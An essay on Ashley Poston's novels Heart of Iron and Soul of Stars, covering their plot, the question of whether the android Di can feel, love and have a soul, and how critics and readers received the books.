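# Ashley Poston's Soul of Stars and whether androids have souls

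## The two novels and their story

*Soul of Stars* is a young adult space opera by the American novelist Ashley Poston. It completes the story begun in *Heart of Iron*, where Ana, an outlaw who grew up on a pirate ship, learns that she is the lost heir to the Iron Kingdom, an interplanetary monarchy. Ana loves an android, D09, whom she calls Di. The kingdom outlaws free Metals, as androids like Di are called, and uses a program called the HIVE to take away their free will. Both books therefore keep returning to whether Di can feel anything, whether he can love Ana in return, and whether he has something like a soul that the HIVE might not reach.

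Balzer + Bray, an imprint of HarperCollins, published *Heart of Iron* in February 2018. The exact day is uncertain because Kirkus Reviews gives 13 February, while Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books, gives 27 February. The hardcover of the sequel, *Soul of Stars*, went on sale on 23 July 2019, according to HarperCollins' page for the book, and HarperCollins released the paperback on 18 August 2020. The publisher lists the sequel as space opera, epic fantasy and LGBTQ+ romance, a mix that fits a plot whose enemies include both a computer program and a god.

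The series has only these two books, and one reader on the review site The StoryGraph advises treating them as a single long novel. Each has short chapters and runs to well over 400 pages. School Library Journal's review notes that the narration of the first book, *Heart of Iron*, rotates among several characters. The four main ones are Ana, Di, a young nobleman named Robb and a pilot named Jax.

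### Anastasia in space

In 1918 revolutionaries killed the last tsar of Russia, Nicholas II, and his family. Rumours persisted for decades that his seventeen-year-old daughter Anastasia had escaped. The animated film *Anastasia* (1997) turned the rumour into a romance. An orphan with no memory of her childhood learns that she is the princess, and she falls in love with Dimitri, a former palace servant who helped her escape as a child.

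Poston keeps much of this. A fire kills the royal family seven years before *Heart of Iron* opens, and Ana has burn scars and no memory of her life before the pirates found her. A grandmother, the Grand Duchess, survives at court, and one villain's name sounds like Rasputin's. The main change is to Dimitri, whose counterpart in the novel is the robot D09, as the StoryGraph reader bergelicious818 points out.

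That substitution changes the love story. In the film, the couple quarrel at first and slowly warm to each other, and aliciasrealm, reviewing *Heart of Iron*, had hoped for the same progression in the novel. But Ana and Di are best friends from the first page, and the doubt in their story is whether Di can feel what Ana feels.

In a 2018 interview with Nicole Brinkley for the site LGBTQ Reads, Poston said she had been writing *Heart of Iron* for six years and knew that much of any lost-royal story would be "unremarkable", so she wanted to "make the characters the story, not the trope itself". Robb was an antagonist in one draft and a martyr in the next, and his character worked only when she put him alongside Jax, a sarcastic starship pilot. She had not originally planned to give Jax his own chapters. She said she ultimately wanted to tell a story about home, including the people who make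 one and the people one has to leave to find it.

### The Iron Kingdom and the four leads

The oldest part of the plot comes from the kingdom's religion. According to its scripture, the Cantos of Light, the realm lay in shadow until a daughter born of light drove the night away. Her enemy, the Great Dark, promised to return after a thousand years. The daughter became the Moon Goddess, and the Iron Crown, supposedly made from her heart, rusts at the touch of anyone unfit to wear it. Only the Armorov family can hold it safely. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Heart of Iron*, Ana is the first daughter born to that family in a thousand years. Because her birth coincides with the Great Dark's promised return, believers take her for the Goddess reborn.

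The Metals are much more recent. According to Melanie, a Goodreads reviewer, people built them about twenty years before the story to treat plague victims. Then came the fire, which the kingdom blames on a Metal rebellion. The kingdom responded with the HIVE, a common control into which it absorbs rogue Metals instead of imprisoning them. They then serve as obedient guards called Messiers. When the first novel opens, Di is one of the last Metals still free.

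Di and Ana drifted through space until Captain Siege, a feared pirate, took them aboard her ship, the *Dossier*. Siege and her wife, Talle, are the nearest thing Ana has to parents. Nobody in the kingdom finds the marriage remarkable; Poston told Brinkley that its people have no words for gay or straight because they never needed any. Ana is loyal and headstrong, and her plans usually put the crew in danger. Di is more cautious, but he goes along with them because she would get into worse trouble without him.

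Robb Valerio belongs to the Ironbloods, the kingdom's nobility. His mother is ruthless, and his brother Erik expects to be the next emperor. Jax is a Solani, one of a people who once read fates in the stars. He still can, and he wears gloves because he sees how people will die when his bare skin touches them. A passage on Goodreads describes a people who had lost the gift and treated the one who kept it "as a weapon", which partly explains why Jax left home. He has also concealed that he is a prince whose real name is C'zar Taizu.

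### *Heart of Iron*

As the story starts, Di has begun to glitch. Spare parts for an illegal android are almost impossible to get, so Ana hopes to find the *Tsarina*, a missing ship that may hold a way to repair him. Bailey Cavender explains in The Silver Petticoat Review's *Heart of Iron* that Robb is after the same ship because his father vanished on the night of the fire and Robb believes he is still alive. Robb gets to the coordinates first, but the theft goes wrong and he ends up a fugitive on the *Dossier*, with his family in pursuit. Di expects the glitch to destroy him and is determined only that the HIVE will not take him.

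Di appears to die on the expedition. In a scene quoted on Goodreads' *Heart of Iron Quotes*, he pushes his hand into a starship's console and grabs its hard drive while a hostile program attacks his own systems. Just before he crushes the drive, he knows that he will miss Ana. She sees him die, but he later returns, somewhat changed. Early in the book he touches his metal mouth and feels nothing, physically or emotionally. When he and Ana are reunited, he feels her tears soaking into the shoulder of his uniform.

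Jax has foreseen Robb's death, but Robb also survives, after nearly bleeding to death in the cargo bay. This shakes Jax badly, because he had always believed that fate ran in one direction, like a river, and now he is falling in love with someone who should be dead.

Robb's mother has most of the company hauled back to the kingdom's space station. Robb is the first to guess who Ana is, and the medallion she has worn all along proves that she is Ananke Armorov, the emperor's daughter. Ana replaces Erik as heir to the throne, and the Grand Duchess, overjoyed, begins to plan a coronation.

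Ana does not settle into the palace. She discovers what really happened on the night her family died. The book also reveals that Metals were once human, which the reader erinreadsbooks mentions in a review of *Heart of Iron*. Di therefore has a past that neither he nor Ana remembers.

Then someone else claims the throne, and the crown does not rust at this claimant's touch either. The reviewer for New York Journal of Books withholds the name. Since Di reigns as Emperor in the sequel, the claimant is almost certainly Di, whom the HIVE has by now taken over. He stabs Ana in the stomach while whispering that he wishes he had let her burn.

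Ana survives and doesn't tell the crew about the whisper. She argues instead that Di knew exactly how to kill her, yet she is alive. Talle calls him a brainwashed, murdering robot. Siege hesitates but agrees to follow Ana. By the end, the HIVE has Di's body and the Great Dark sits on the throne. In the closing lines, Ana is holding Di's memory core, the removable part that stores a Metal's memories, and it is still pulsing.

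### *Soul of Stars*

The sequel opens several months later, when most of the galaxy believes that Ana is dead. She is looking for Starbright, the only person to have hacked into the HIVE and survived, hoping to get Di back the same way. In desperation, she takes a risk that has serious consequences for the crew. The book's jacket describes this story, but according to tovetott's review of *Soul of Stars*, the novel introduces or disposes of all of it within about fifty pages. The rest is aftermath and pursuit, as the friends realise that their chief enemy is the Great Dark, not the HIVE.

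*Heart of Iron* loosely followed the events of the film, but *Soul of Stars* has a plot of its own, as _persephone_ observes in a review. A few allusions remain, including a nod to "In a Crowd of Thousands", a song from the stage musical. The legend's memory loss also returns, but it moves from the royal orphan, who had forgotten who she was in the first book, to Di. He spends much of the second book as the HIVE's Emperor and narrates chapters in that state, until he finally remembers himself.

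Hidden in Pages notes in a review of *Soul of Stars* that, with Di on the other side, more of the story follows Robb and Jax. Jax has to return to the home he fled and the fate he left there. Robb learns who Jax really is and begins to wonder how well he knows him, and whether he himself belongs among these outcasts. In another review of the novel, valpyre names two new characters, Elara and Xu. Xu has some earlier history with the HIVE.

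In an extract on Goodreads' page for *Soul of Stars*, Ana remembers a man named Redveard warning her that love and sarcastic quips would not save a Metal. She concedes that he was right and is no longer sure that anything will. She still plans to get "the heart", probably the Moon Goddess's, defeat the Great Dark and bring back Di.

The fullest account of how this turns out is nyeran's Italian review on The StoryGraph. According to the review, the crew finds Viera, an old acquaintance who disappeared six months earlier, on a ship where prisoners become androids. She is the only one there who is still human. Nobody asks why, even after she is the first to say that there is a spy on board and it becomes clear that she is right. Viera is the spy, and she survives the book.

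Jax comes closer to dying. He burns up all the light inside him, the force that keeps a Solani alive, and falls into something between a coma and death. He wakes, goes to rescue his friends from a vessel that nyeran calls the ark, and chooses to stay behind, trapped, when it is about to explode. A figure named Koren Vey then speaks to him, touches him and apparently passes new light into him. Afterwards he can control his visions and finally touch people. The novel does not explain how this is possible.

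In the largest reversal, the Goddess turns out to be Captain Siege, whose hair has changed colour with her moods since the beginning, and not Ana, whom the first book hailed as the deity reborn. Poston hinted at this in 2018, when she promised Brinkley that the second book would explore Siege's past and how it relates to the revelations of the first. The discovery leaves Ana an empress with no powers or prophecy behind her. She fights because other people need her, and nyeran likes her more for it.

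Divinity does not win the battle either. The final opponent is Mellifare, evidently the Great Dark under another name. Siege shoots her, and so does Ana, with an ordinary weapon that anyone could have fired, but Di kills her. Some Goodreads readers finished the book without learning what the Great Dark was, where it came from or what it wanted.

Ana and Di end the book together. _persephone_ describes them as going from childhood friends to lovers, then enemies, then lovers again over the two novels. Poston keeps them at odds for most of *Soul of Stars*, then quickly reunites them and gives them very few pages to be happy.

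## Are the Metals persons? Feeling, free will and memory

The reunion at the end of *Soul of Stars* is happy only if Di is somebody who can come back. The Iron Kingdom's laws treat him as a dangerous machine, and early in *Heart of Iron* Di does not think much better of himself. The kingdom does not recognize him as a person, a being to whom people owe the same moral regard they give a human. Poston never lists what a person needs, but she repeatedly tests whether Di can feel, acts of his own free will, and is still the same individual without his memories or his body.

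### Can Di feel?

Early in the first book, Ana promises Di that she will always come back for him and kisses him on the mouth for the first time. He times the kiss at 1.3 seconds and puts the chance that something supernatural binds her to her promise at under one percent. The narration has already ruled out any feeling on his part. In a passage that a reader copied onto Goodreads, Ana also reasons that Metals have no emotions, so he could never return her love, and she tells herself that she doesn't love him.

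Di doesn't behave like this description of him. The promise keeps echoing through his processors, however unlikely he thinks it is. When somebody wants a seat kept literally warm, he apologises for having no heaters in his rear. He starts to tell Ana that he isn't worth the trouble she is taking over him. None of this proves much, since a machine might learn how jokes work without finding anything funny. Even his concern for Ana could come from his design, because people built the Metals to look after the sick.

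His apparent death is better evidence. According to the text on Goodreads, he feels no pain as he crushes the hard drive, yet he knows that he will miss Ana. Since he is about to be gone, he won't be able to miss anyone later, so the thought makes sense mainly as a description of what he already feels.

Two reviewers on Goodreads disagree about whether Di changes. Elle, who posts as ellexamines, thinks he develops feelings because he meets a girl, and would have preferred that he had them all along, hidden from the reader. Destiny, of the blog Howling Libraries, finds him capable of more emotion than any other Metal from the start. Destiny also quotes a line in which Di "could not want" and then badly wants to exist a little longer beside Ana. Destiny's reading fits the hard-drive scene better. Di's chapters follow his own thoughts, so the statement that he cannot feel may only be what he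 believes about himself, a belief so common in the kingdom that even his best friend shares it.

When his memories later flood back, they bring despair, anger, laughter and love, and all of it hurts. By then Di is plainly sentient, meaning he can feel or experience something. But if he was always exceptional, we can learn little from his case about the Metals the kingdom has already taken. Poston gives at least one other Metal a sympathetic scene. Lilly, who reviews as Lair of Books, describes a crowd viciously attacking a Metal who had only tried to show his respect at a royal event.

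### The kingdom's case for the HIVE

The kingdom's argument is about safety and doesn't address feelings. Metals rebelled and murdered the royal family, so any Metal outside the kingdom's control might kill again. Prison would only confine such a Metal, whereas the HIVE makes it obedient and even useful.

The story of the massacre is false, or at least badly incomplete. Kirkus Reviews writes that the Emperor's family "is known to have been murdered" in the android rebellion, and the kingdom's people believe this. But New York Journal of Books treats the culprit's identity as a mystery that Poston solves near the end, and doesn't reveal the name. Readers who knew the Anastasia legend suspected someone much earlier. Angelica, another reviewer on Goodreads, thought it obvious who had tried to kill Ana, and Elle thought the Rasputin figure gave himself away by page two. This is presumably Rasovant,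 whom Ana and Robb agree to investigate. He is the most likely human culprit, though the Great Dark is the greater enemy behind the kingdom's troubles.

Even if the story were true, it would count only against the Metals who took part. The kingdom had lived with Metals for some thirteen years before the palace burned. Yet according to Kirkus, the HIVE has infected most Metals, and Di is illegal simply because he isn't infected.

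The novel directly answers the claim that free Metals are dangerous. When someone calls them "unpredictable", the narration points out that humans, Solani and Cercians (another of the kingdom's peoples) are unpredictable too, and that the kingdom doesn't try to control their minds. This is a good reply because the kingdom must then explain what makes Metals different. A defender of the kingdom might answer that Metals are stronger than humans or harder to stop. That could justify watching them closely, and perhaps locking some of them up, but it is a poor reason for taking away the mind of a Metal who has done nothing wrong.

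The HIVE doesn't make anyone safer either. It turns scattered individuals into a single force of guards, which anyone who seizes control of the HIVE can command. School Library Journal mentions a sinister plan to conscript an army, and a speaker in *Heart of Iron* promises that the kingdom will be stronger with "an army under the Goddess". By the last page, the Great Dark has the throne. The kingdom feared an uprising by free Metals, and its remedy has given its worst enemy control of many unfree ones.

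The policy also conflicts with the idea that Metals are mere machines. In the novel's description, quoted by New York Journal of Books, the kingdom stripped them of free will "instead of imprisonment". Nobody can take free will from a thing that never had any, and people don't normally consider prison for faulty equipment. The kingdom also accuses the Metals of rebellion and murder. Those charges only make sense against someone who could have chosen otherwise, so they count against the reply that "free will" is just a loose name for running without supervision. The kingdom is inconsistent in holding Metals responsible for these crimes while treating them as equipment when it needs guards.

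Humans in the story can lose some of their freedom too. Utopia State of Mind's blog review *Heart of Iron by Ashley Poston*, which highlights agency and consciousness as themes, describes "vox collars" that make it very painful for the wearer to talk. The wearer still wants to speak and can decide to bear the pain, but a Metal in the HIVE has lost the ability to decide, which helps explain why Di would rather let the glitch destroy him than join it.

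Ana is not sure how free he is. When he returns from the dead, she blames herself, because he went aboard the ship with her and he always goes where she goes. He answers that he went because he wanted to. A machine built to be loyal might give the same answer, so this doesn't settle the matter. His disagreement with her is stronger evidence of his freedom. He thinks she is risking too much to repair him, and he would hardly object if he could only go along with her wishes.

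### Is Di to blame for stabbing Ana?

If the HIVE had completely removed Di's will by the time he stabbed Ana, he is not to blame for it. Talle calls him both "brainwashed," which excuses him, and "murdering," which accuses him, so the description doesn't quite settle whether he was responsible.

Ana takes her survival as a sign that "the HIVE didn't take everything". This is not a strong argument, because the HIVE might have had its own reason to leave her alive, or she may just have been lucky. She also decides that the whisper she hid from the crew was not really Di, so she credits him with sparing her but blames the HIVE for everything else he did in the same few seconds.

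Her position is consistent if Di was resisting when he stabbed her. If someone grabs a man's arm and forces him to strike, and the man manages to turn the knife a little, he deserves credit for the turn and no blame for the blow. Ana could then forgive Di without pretending that he was absent. The crew cannot check whether he resisted, and Siege seems to agree more out of love for Ana than because the argument has convinced her. Di does come back in the sequel, as Ana hoped, but he might have done so even if nothing of him had been present during the stabbing.

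### The memory core

Di's memory core is already failing when *Heart of Iron* begins. According to Melanie's review on Goodreads, he needs a new core and Ana is looking for a new body for him. A new body with the old core would give Ana back the friend she grew up with, but a new core would give her a working Metal that had never met her, unless someone first copied his memories into it.

The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person extends as far back as their memory of earlier thoughts and actions. By that standard, the core matters more than the body. At the end of the first book, the Emperor would be somebody else in Di's body, and Di would be the small pulsing core in Ana's hand, which she holds on to as if it were him.

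But there is no sign that the core can think or feel by itself. It is more like a diary that holds everything Di would need to be himself again. The Emperor, however, does think. New York Journal of Books quotes a description of the Messiers as "obedient and unthinking", yet the HIVE'd Di narrates chapters of the sequel, and tovetott, reviewing it on The StoryGraph, admires how well Poston conveys the experience of someone inside the HIVE. So a Metal can lose his freedom and his past and still have experiences. If ordinary Messiers are at all like Di in this respect, the kingdom has been using conscious prisoners as guards.

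Other characters don't always treat the Emperor as a stranger. In a scene on Goodreads' *Soul of Stars Quotes*, someone about to kill a frightened man with a lightsword says of Ana, "She is mine." The man replies, "you were hers, too." He is looking into the metal face of a machine called the XO but talking to Di, who may be acting through it. If so, Di is no longer necessarily where his body is, and his core is in a third place. The man still speaks to him as someone who shares a past with Ana and could be reminded of it.

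In a simile that tovetott quotes from the book, familiarity scratches at the back of a man's head like a dog at a door. The simile would suit Di in this state, though it may describe someone else. He does eventually remember who he is, and from then on Poston treats him as the same Di. If he also remembers his time as Emperor, then on Locke's view the stabbing would be something he did, and to excuse it he would have to say that he wasn't free, not that he was someone else.

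### Who the Metals were

Everything so far would also apply to a mind that engineers had built from nothing, but the Metals were not made that way. In a StoryGraph review of *Heart of Iron*, erinreadsbooks says that they "were once human", and other readers' accounts of the sequel fit with this. Nyeran's StoryGraph review describes the ship where captives become androids. Ladywestfall, who admits to being confused by much of the book, took the HIVE to be a way of putting souls in a robot. This probably confuses making a Metal with taking control of one, but it does suggest that something of the human goes into the machine. The plague may explain where the first of these humans came from, since some of the victims the Metals supposedly treated may have become Metals themselves.

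Di was therefore somebody before he was D09, but reviewers are careful not to say who. Amber J, writing about the sequel on Goodreads, was surprised by who he had been and whom he had known. Kirkus's list of the first book's characters includes "a noble young man with no memory", which fits Di better than it fits Robb or Jax. "Di" could also be short for Dimitri, his counterpart in the film, and his whisper to Ana about letting her burn implies that he saved her from the fire. He was probably a young man with some connection to the court.

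This changes what the novels defend. The kingdom has enslaved people whose bodies have changed, rather than failed to notice that its machines have come to life. The remark that humans, too, are unpredictable turns out to be about these same people. Di's feelings also become less mysterious, because he may be recovering something he had as a human. But the novels mostly leave aside the harder question of what people would owe a mind with no human past.

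The revelation relieved some readers on The StoryGraph. Until then, Erinreadsbooks had found it off-putting that Ana loved something without emotions. Kerrisbooks13 found the romance less strange as later discoveries made Di seem "more human". But Ana and the crew take Di in and share their lives with him when, as far as anyone knows, he is a machine, and Ana tells him that he is more than the sum of his parts. That half of *Heart of Iron* still supports judging a mind by how it behaves.

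Some minds in the story have no obvious human past. These include EOS, a little bot that follows Di around and that he affectionately calls his can opener, and the HIVE, which HarperCollins describes as a "dark AI program". Di dreads being absorbed by the HIVE and no longer having a mind of his own. The conflict is between individual minds in machines and a collective mind that absorbs them. If being a program were enough to make the HIVE an enemy, Ana would have to object to EOS as well. In the sequel, even the HIVE is secondary to a god.

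### What becomes of the other Metals

*Soul of Stars* only partly settles Ana's doubt about whether Metals can be saved. Di's recovery shows that one can, and Mellifare's defeat removes the power that had turned the HIVE against Ana and her friends. But readers who describe the ending in detail for Di and the crew of the *Dossier* don't mention the Messiers being freed. Even nyeran, who follows the stories of a spy and a dying pilot to the last pages, doesn't mention the Messiers.

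Freeing the Metals might not be simple either. Elle and Melanie both describe the HIVE as controlling Metals' minds, but Elle adds that it erases those minds. A mind that was only controlled could recover when the control ends, but an erased one would need to get its memories from somewhere else. Di had Ana to keep his core safe while he was gone.

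## Love as evidence of a soul

Ana keeps Di's memory core safe because she loves him, and their romance implies that he has a soul, because he loves and anything that loves has a soul. Readers have to piece this argument together from kisses, promises and scattered uses of the word "soul". The claim that anything that loves has a soul is the weaker premise, because it depends on what "soul" means, but Poston gives much more attention to whether Di loves.

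### Two kisses

At first Ana thinks that Di, an android, can't love. In the excerpt printed with Brinkley's interview, Captain Siege is playing cards with her wife, Talle, when she eats the bread Talle has just buttered out of her hand. Talle protests that it was hers, and Siege answers, "Ours." Di once told Ana he was surprised that two such opposite people could fall in love. Ana understands why they fit but can't explain it to him, and she often wonders whether he would feel the same about her "if he was programmed to have emotions".

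Ana worries that Di lacks the programming to love. She seems quite ready to accept his love if he had that programming, whereas people who doubt that robots can love often say that a programmed feeling would be fake.

He times Ana's first kiss to a tenth of a second and feels nothing. Before a later kiss, quoted on Goodreads, he has returned from his apparent death with hair she can run her fingers through and a mouth that can taste. This time there is "no room" for calculations. He doesn't want to let go, and he thinks of this wish as "selfish" and "damning", then as "human". When Ana draws back and asks, "You, too?", he promises, "On iron and stars."

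Ana swore the same oath when she promised to come back for him, and Di gave it almost no chance of having supernatural force. Now he uses it himself. Ana has never believed much in the Moon Goddess either, but in a passage quoted on Goodreads, she expects to die and prays for the first time, asking to see Di again. Each has found a use for religious language because of the other, though neither has necessarily become a believer.

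Di already wanted to go on existing beside Ana when he had a metal mouth. A sceptic could say that only his body has changed, since a body that can taste will naturally get more out of a kiss, but this explains how he can feel the kiss and not why he wants it from her. Ana also loved Di before he had a face anyone would call handsome, and Cavender makes the related point that their love grew out of years of trust and has little to do with looks.

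Poston told Brinkley that she places herself somewhere on the asexual spectrum, which includes people who feel little or no sexual attraction or feel it only in certain circumstances, and that she wrote Ana to be on it too. She added that asexual people can enjoy kissing. She cared about showing a character who loves deeply even "without some of the more sexual attractions".

Poston's remark answers one easy objection to the idea that Di can love. If love required sexual desire, a Metal with no sense of touch could not love anyone, but neither could many people. Poston was talking about Ana, though, and her remark fits Di less well. In the later kiss, he presses for more closeness even when Ana is as near as she can get. Dani, who reviews on Goodreads as Perspective of a Writer, describes him as a robot who comes to have sexual feelings.

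### Could his devotion be programming?

Two readers on The StoryGraph explain Di's attachment to Ana differently. One, bergelicious818, says damage to his memory core makes him develop "something" for her, which can't quite be feelings because he is incapable of those. The other, amym84, thinks his connection to her is "more than simply programming", even if he can't name it.

The damage theory doesn't make Di's attachment unreal. If a fault caused it, nobody designed it, so he isn't just following instructions. Someone who falls in love during a fever may still be in love after it passes, and the way to find out is to wait. Di's love lasts well beyond the body in which he was glitching.

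The possibility that Di is working as designed is harder to dismiss. Metals were supposedly medical robots, and Di protected Ana when she was an injured child. Nicki Chapelway, who gave up on *Heart of Iron* after about thirty pages, complained on Goodreads that the robot had practically raised Ana. A designer of Metals would have wanted them to have a nurse's or guardian's devotion. Cavender stresses that Ana and Di would each die for the other, but Di's willingness is weak evidence, because a good medical robot might also sacrifice itself for a patient.

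The later kiss is better evidence, because Di's feelings there would be of no use to a patient. He wants to stay for his own sake and thinks he shouldn't. Neither the longing nor the guilt is obviously necessary in a program for keeping Ana safe. Another passage on Goodreads makes the point more lightly. Di looks at Ana's face and reflects that he knows it better than his own circuitry, even though he has blueprints for that.

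Someone could still build a robot with selfish longings, perhaps to make it a more convincing companion. The novels don't address whether such a robot's love would be real, because nobody seems to have designed Di to love Ana. But human love also has causes that the lover didn't choose, in biology and upbringing, and few people think these make it counterfeit. Love would be counterfeit if there were no feeling behind the behaviour. Di's own chapters show the reader that he has feelings, but characters such as Talle can't see into his mind.

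### "It was selfish and it was human"

Di calls his longing human and then, for a moment, "allowed himself to be" human. This could mean that a machine has to become human before its love counts. Cait Jacobs has a similar difficulty in a Goodreads review of the sequel, where she names Di as a favourite and then supposes that "person" isn't the right word for him.

The rest of the story doesn't support such a strict standard. Jax, a Solani, thinks of Robb as "the human boy" while falling in love with him, so humans were never the only ones in the Iron Kingdom who could love. Di has lived among humans for years and is probably borrowing their word for a feeling he was supposed to be unable to have.

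Poston also describes that feeling in terms of Di's machinery, showing that he doesn't have to stop being a machine to love Ana. The kiss lights suns between "his zeroes and ones". When his memories return, happiness rushes along his fibre optics like fizzy soda. In a line Destiny quotes on Goodreads, Ana's heart beats while his wires hum, and there are no words for what they are together.

In Forever Young Adult's review of *Heart of Iron*, Mandy argues that a being whose neural pathways are wires and polymers may still be alive. But Mandy likes androids who are "more human than robot", and so still judges androids by how human they are. Being alive also doesn't imply having a soul, at least for anyone who doubts that plants have souls. Still, if the material makes no difference to whether Di is alive, someone who thinks it makes a difference to whether he has a soul needs a reason, and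 the novels don't contain one.

### What the books mean by "soul"

The kingdom's religion refers more to hearts than to souls. The Moon Goddess's heart is supposedly in the Iron Crown, and the Great Dark swears on its "heart of iron" to return. The belief in the Goddess's rebirth implies something like a soul, since whatever comes back must outlast one body and enter another. But the scripture is far older than the Metals, and the verses that readers quote don't mention machines.

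Di, like the Great Dark, has an iron heart and promises to return. In a scene quoted on Goodreads, Ana whispers that she saw him die. He tells her that he will always come back to her, and he believes it "with all his iron heart". If the first novel's title refers to both Di and the Great Dark, an iron heart may belong to a lover or a destroyer. A priest of the Goddess could accept that Di loves Ana and still deny that he has an immortal soul. To persuade the priest, Ana would need a doctrine that connects love with immortality, and the quoted scripture doesn't contain one.

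The word "soul" has a romantic meaning in *Soul of Stars*. A reader called mor quotes a line on Goodreads in which someone explains that an expression is closer to "my soul" or "my other half", as though the same stardust had once made up both people. The quotation doesn't name the speaker, but it sounds like a translation. In the first book, Robb asks what "ma'alor", Jax's endearment for him, means, but Jax is too embarrassed to answer and kisses him instead. The stardust line is almost certainly the answer, so it is about Jax and Robb and can't be used as evidence about Di.

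Jax's statement that Robb is his soul wouldn't help Di much anyway, because it is different from saying that Robb has a soul. If Di called Ana his soul, we would learn how much he loved her, but not whether he had a soul himself.

A more useful passage from the sequel, which Jacobs also quotes on Goodreads, calls love stubborn, impatient and self-centred, nearly the reverse of the Bible's description of love as patient and kind. This fits Di's discovery that his own longing is selfish. In the passage, love that seems to have gone hides "in the crevices of your soul" and stays there like a scar. Here the soul is the part of someone where love remains even when they can no longer find it.

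In this sense of "soul", the premise that whatever loves has a soul is almost true by definition. If love can last unnoticed, there must be something in the lover for it to last in. The argument then succeeds, but it shows only that Di has an inner self that goes deeper than what he is aware of at any moment. It doesn't show whether any of him would survive the destruction of his body and his core.

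None of the passages readers have quoted from either novel states outright that Metals have souls. The line about crevices comes closest, but it refers to "your soul" in general and, as with the stardust line, readers quote it without naming the speaker.

### Loving Di when he doesn't know her

Speaking to Nerds and Beyond, Poston pitched the sequel by asking, "Do you like murder-bot romances?" For much of the book, Di is the HIVE's Emperor and no longer knows Ana as his friend. Sharon, another Goodreads reviewer, noticed that the couple have more memories together than scenes in the present. Ana again loves someone who can't love her back, but now she knows he once did.

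If loving gave Di a soul, he would lose it whenever the HIVE stopped him from loving. Ana's persistence makes more sense if his love was a sign of a soul he already had. She could still be wrong, because the HIVE might have removed that soul. Her devotion doesn't prove otherwise, since people also go on loving the dead.

"She is mine", apparently said by the HIVE'd Di, sounds more like ownership than love. The reply that he was hers, too, corrects this much as Siege corrected Talle over the bread. In a gentler passage on Goodreads, an unnamed "he", probably Di, would love "her" for "a thousand turns around the sun", which is exactly how long the Great Dark waited to come back.

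Ana is less sure that love can rescue anyone, and has come to share Redveard's view of "love and sarcastic quips". The phrase works as a joke at Poston's own expense, whether or not she intended it, because she had told Brinkley a year earlier that her favourite fictional couples come from "snarky quips and electric conversation". Di began using sarcasm in the first book and apologised that "the literary device" was still new to him.

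Redveard's doubt doesn't weaken the argument about souls. Love may show that there is someone to save even if it can't save him, just as parents can't cure a sick child with love. Ana acts accordingly when she looks for a hacker.

### Di and Claudia Gray's Abel

Di's human past makes it difficult to draw any conclusion about machines in general. He loves Ana before either of them knows that he was once human, so the discovery can't have caused his love. But he may have kept the ability to love from his human life. If so, his story shows that a soul can survive being moved into a machine, but not whether a machine could have a soul of its own. The novels don't settle that question, and readers don't report any machine in them that falls in love without having been human first.

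Sharon, on Goodreads, compares the two books with Claudia Gray's Constellation series, which also explores whether a robot can have feelings. Forever Young Adult's review of its first novel, *Defy the Stars* (2017), describes Noemi, a young soldier who boards a ship that has drifted in space for thirty years and finds an advanced android named Abel. His prime directive is to serve his master, and Noemi becomes his master because she is the only conscious human nearby. They slowly fall in love as she stops treating him as a tool.

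Abel's devotion is more suspect than Di's at the start, because he is under instructions to serve the woman he comes to love. Gray's publisher has no such doubts by the second book. In its description on Bookmate, Abel captains his own ship, is "now fully aware of his soul", and sets out to help Noemi whatever the consequences for him. The two then join forces against the man who created him. The description doesn't explain how Abel could know that he has a soul, but it attributes one to a mechanical man with a known inventor. Poston never has to defend such a claim, because her Metals were once human.

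## How critics and readers received the books

Critics who first reviewed *Heart of Iron* disagreed sharply about whether Poston had crowded too much into one book, and they hardly discussed the question of Di's soul.

### What critics made of *Heart of Iron*

Kirkus Reviews (2017) published an unsigned review in October, four months before the novel came out. It describes "a surplus of angst-ridden back stories told in deeply regrettable prose". The reviewer's examples of these back stories include a prophesied saviour, a hidden prince with a secret power and a nobleman who has lost his memory. To show how Poston misuses words, the reviewer quotes a line in which a voice "warbled with the weight of those words". The reviewer saw potential for a good space adventure but thought the novel didn't fulfil it.

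New York Journal of Books liked much of what Kirkus disliked. Its reviewer called the novel "brilliant and fanciful", found even the minor characters distinct, and thought the four viewpoints gave a fuller picture of events. The reviewer also admired Poston for continuing the story after the heroine learns who she is, which is where a lost-princess story normally ends. The reviewer barely discussed Poston's sentences and so did not address the complaint about them.

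Leah Krippner, of a high school in Machesney Park, Illinois, gave the book a mixed review in School Library Journal. She thought it ran long, but expected the short chapters to draw readers in and the back story to give them "plenty to chew on". She recommended it to fans of Victoria Aveyard's *Red Queen* and to young readers who want something like *Game of Thrones* without the sex.

Booklist's opinion is harder to judge, because the publisher's extracts on Barnes & Noble's page for the novel include only a few words of the review. Booklist calls the book an "exciting Firefly-style space opera", referring to the television series about outlaws on a spaceship, but an ellipsis comes just before "exciting". The publisher also quotes Krippner's comparison with *Game of Thrones* but omits her remark about the length, so its extracts are a poor guide to a reviewer's overall opinion. The starred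 review in the Bulletin of the Center for Children's Books is better evidence, since journals generally reserve stars for books they especially recommend.

Paste's *10 of the Most Anticipated Young Adult Books of 2018* described *Heart of Iron* as a space opera about love, friendship and robots, "as well as maybe loving said robots". At the end of the year, Paste's *The 30 Best Young Adult Novels of 2018* (2018) ranked it nineteenth and called it "completely original", although it is a retelling. In a roundup of the year's successes for queer books, the site LGBTQ Reads listed only this honour for *Heart of Iron*, compared with places on seven lists of the year's best books for Adib Khorram's *Darius the Great Is Not Okay*.

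The other honour came from the American Library Association, whose Rainbow Book List Committee evaluated over 400 young people's books with significant LGBTQ content and chose 107 for *The 2019 Rainbow Book List* (2019). *Heart of Iron* is among them, though not in the committee's Top Ten. Its entry mentions Ana, D09 and "a rich, spoiled Ironblood" but not the LGBTQ content that put the book on the list, such as the Ironblood falling in love with another boy or the captain having a wife.

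### Why the sequel has the higher rating

*Soul of Stars* has no comparable set of professional reviews. Searches for a review in Kirkus, School Library Journal or Booklist turn up nothing, though one may exist. Most of the available opinions of the sequel come from bloggers and from readers on Goodreads and The StoryGraph.

Goodreads readers seem to like *Soul of Stars* better than the first book, *Heart of Iron*. *Soul of Stars* averaged 4.03 out of 5 from 1,864 ratings in February 2026, and *Heart of Iron* averaged 3.75 from 7,433 ratings in March. But the first book had about four times as many ratings, and people who dislike the start of a story seldom finish it, so the sequel's higher average may partly reflect who kept reading. One reader, Destiny, took more than a month to get through *Heart of Iron*, gave it two stars and ruled out reading any sequel.

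*Heart of Iron* may also have reached more people who would never have chosen it. OwlCrate, which mails young adult books to subscribers, included the novel in its March 2018 box. About a tenth of the novel's Goodreads ratings are one or two stars. Without them, its average would be 3.98, close to the sequel's.

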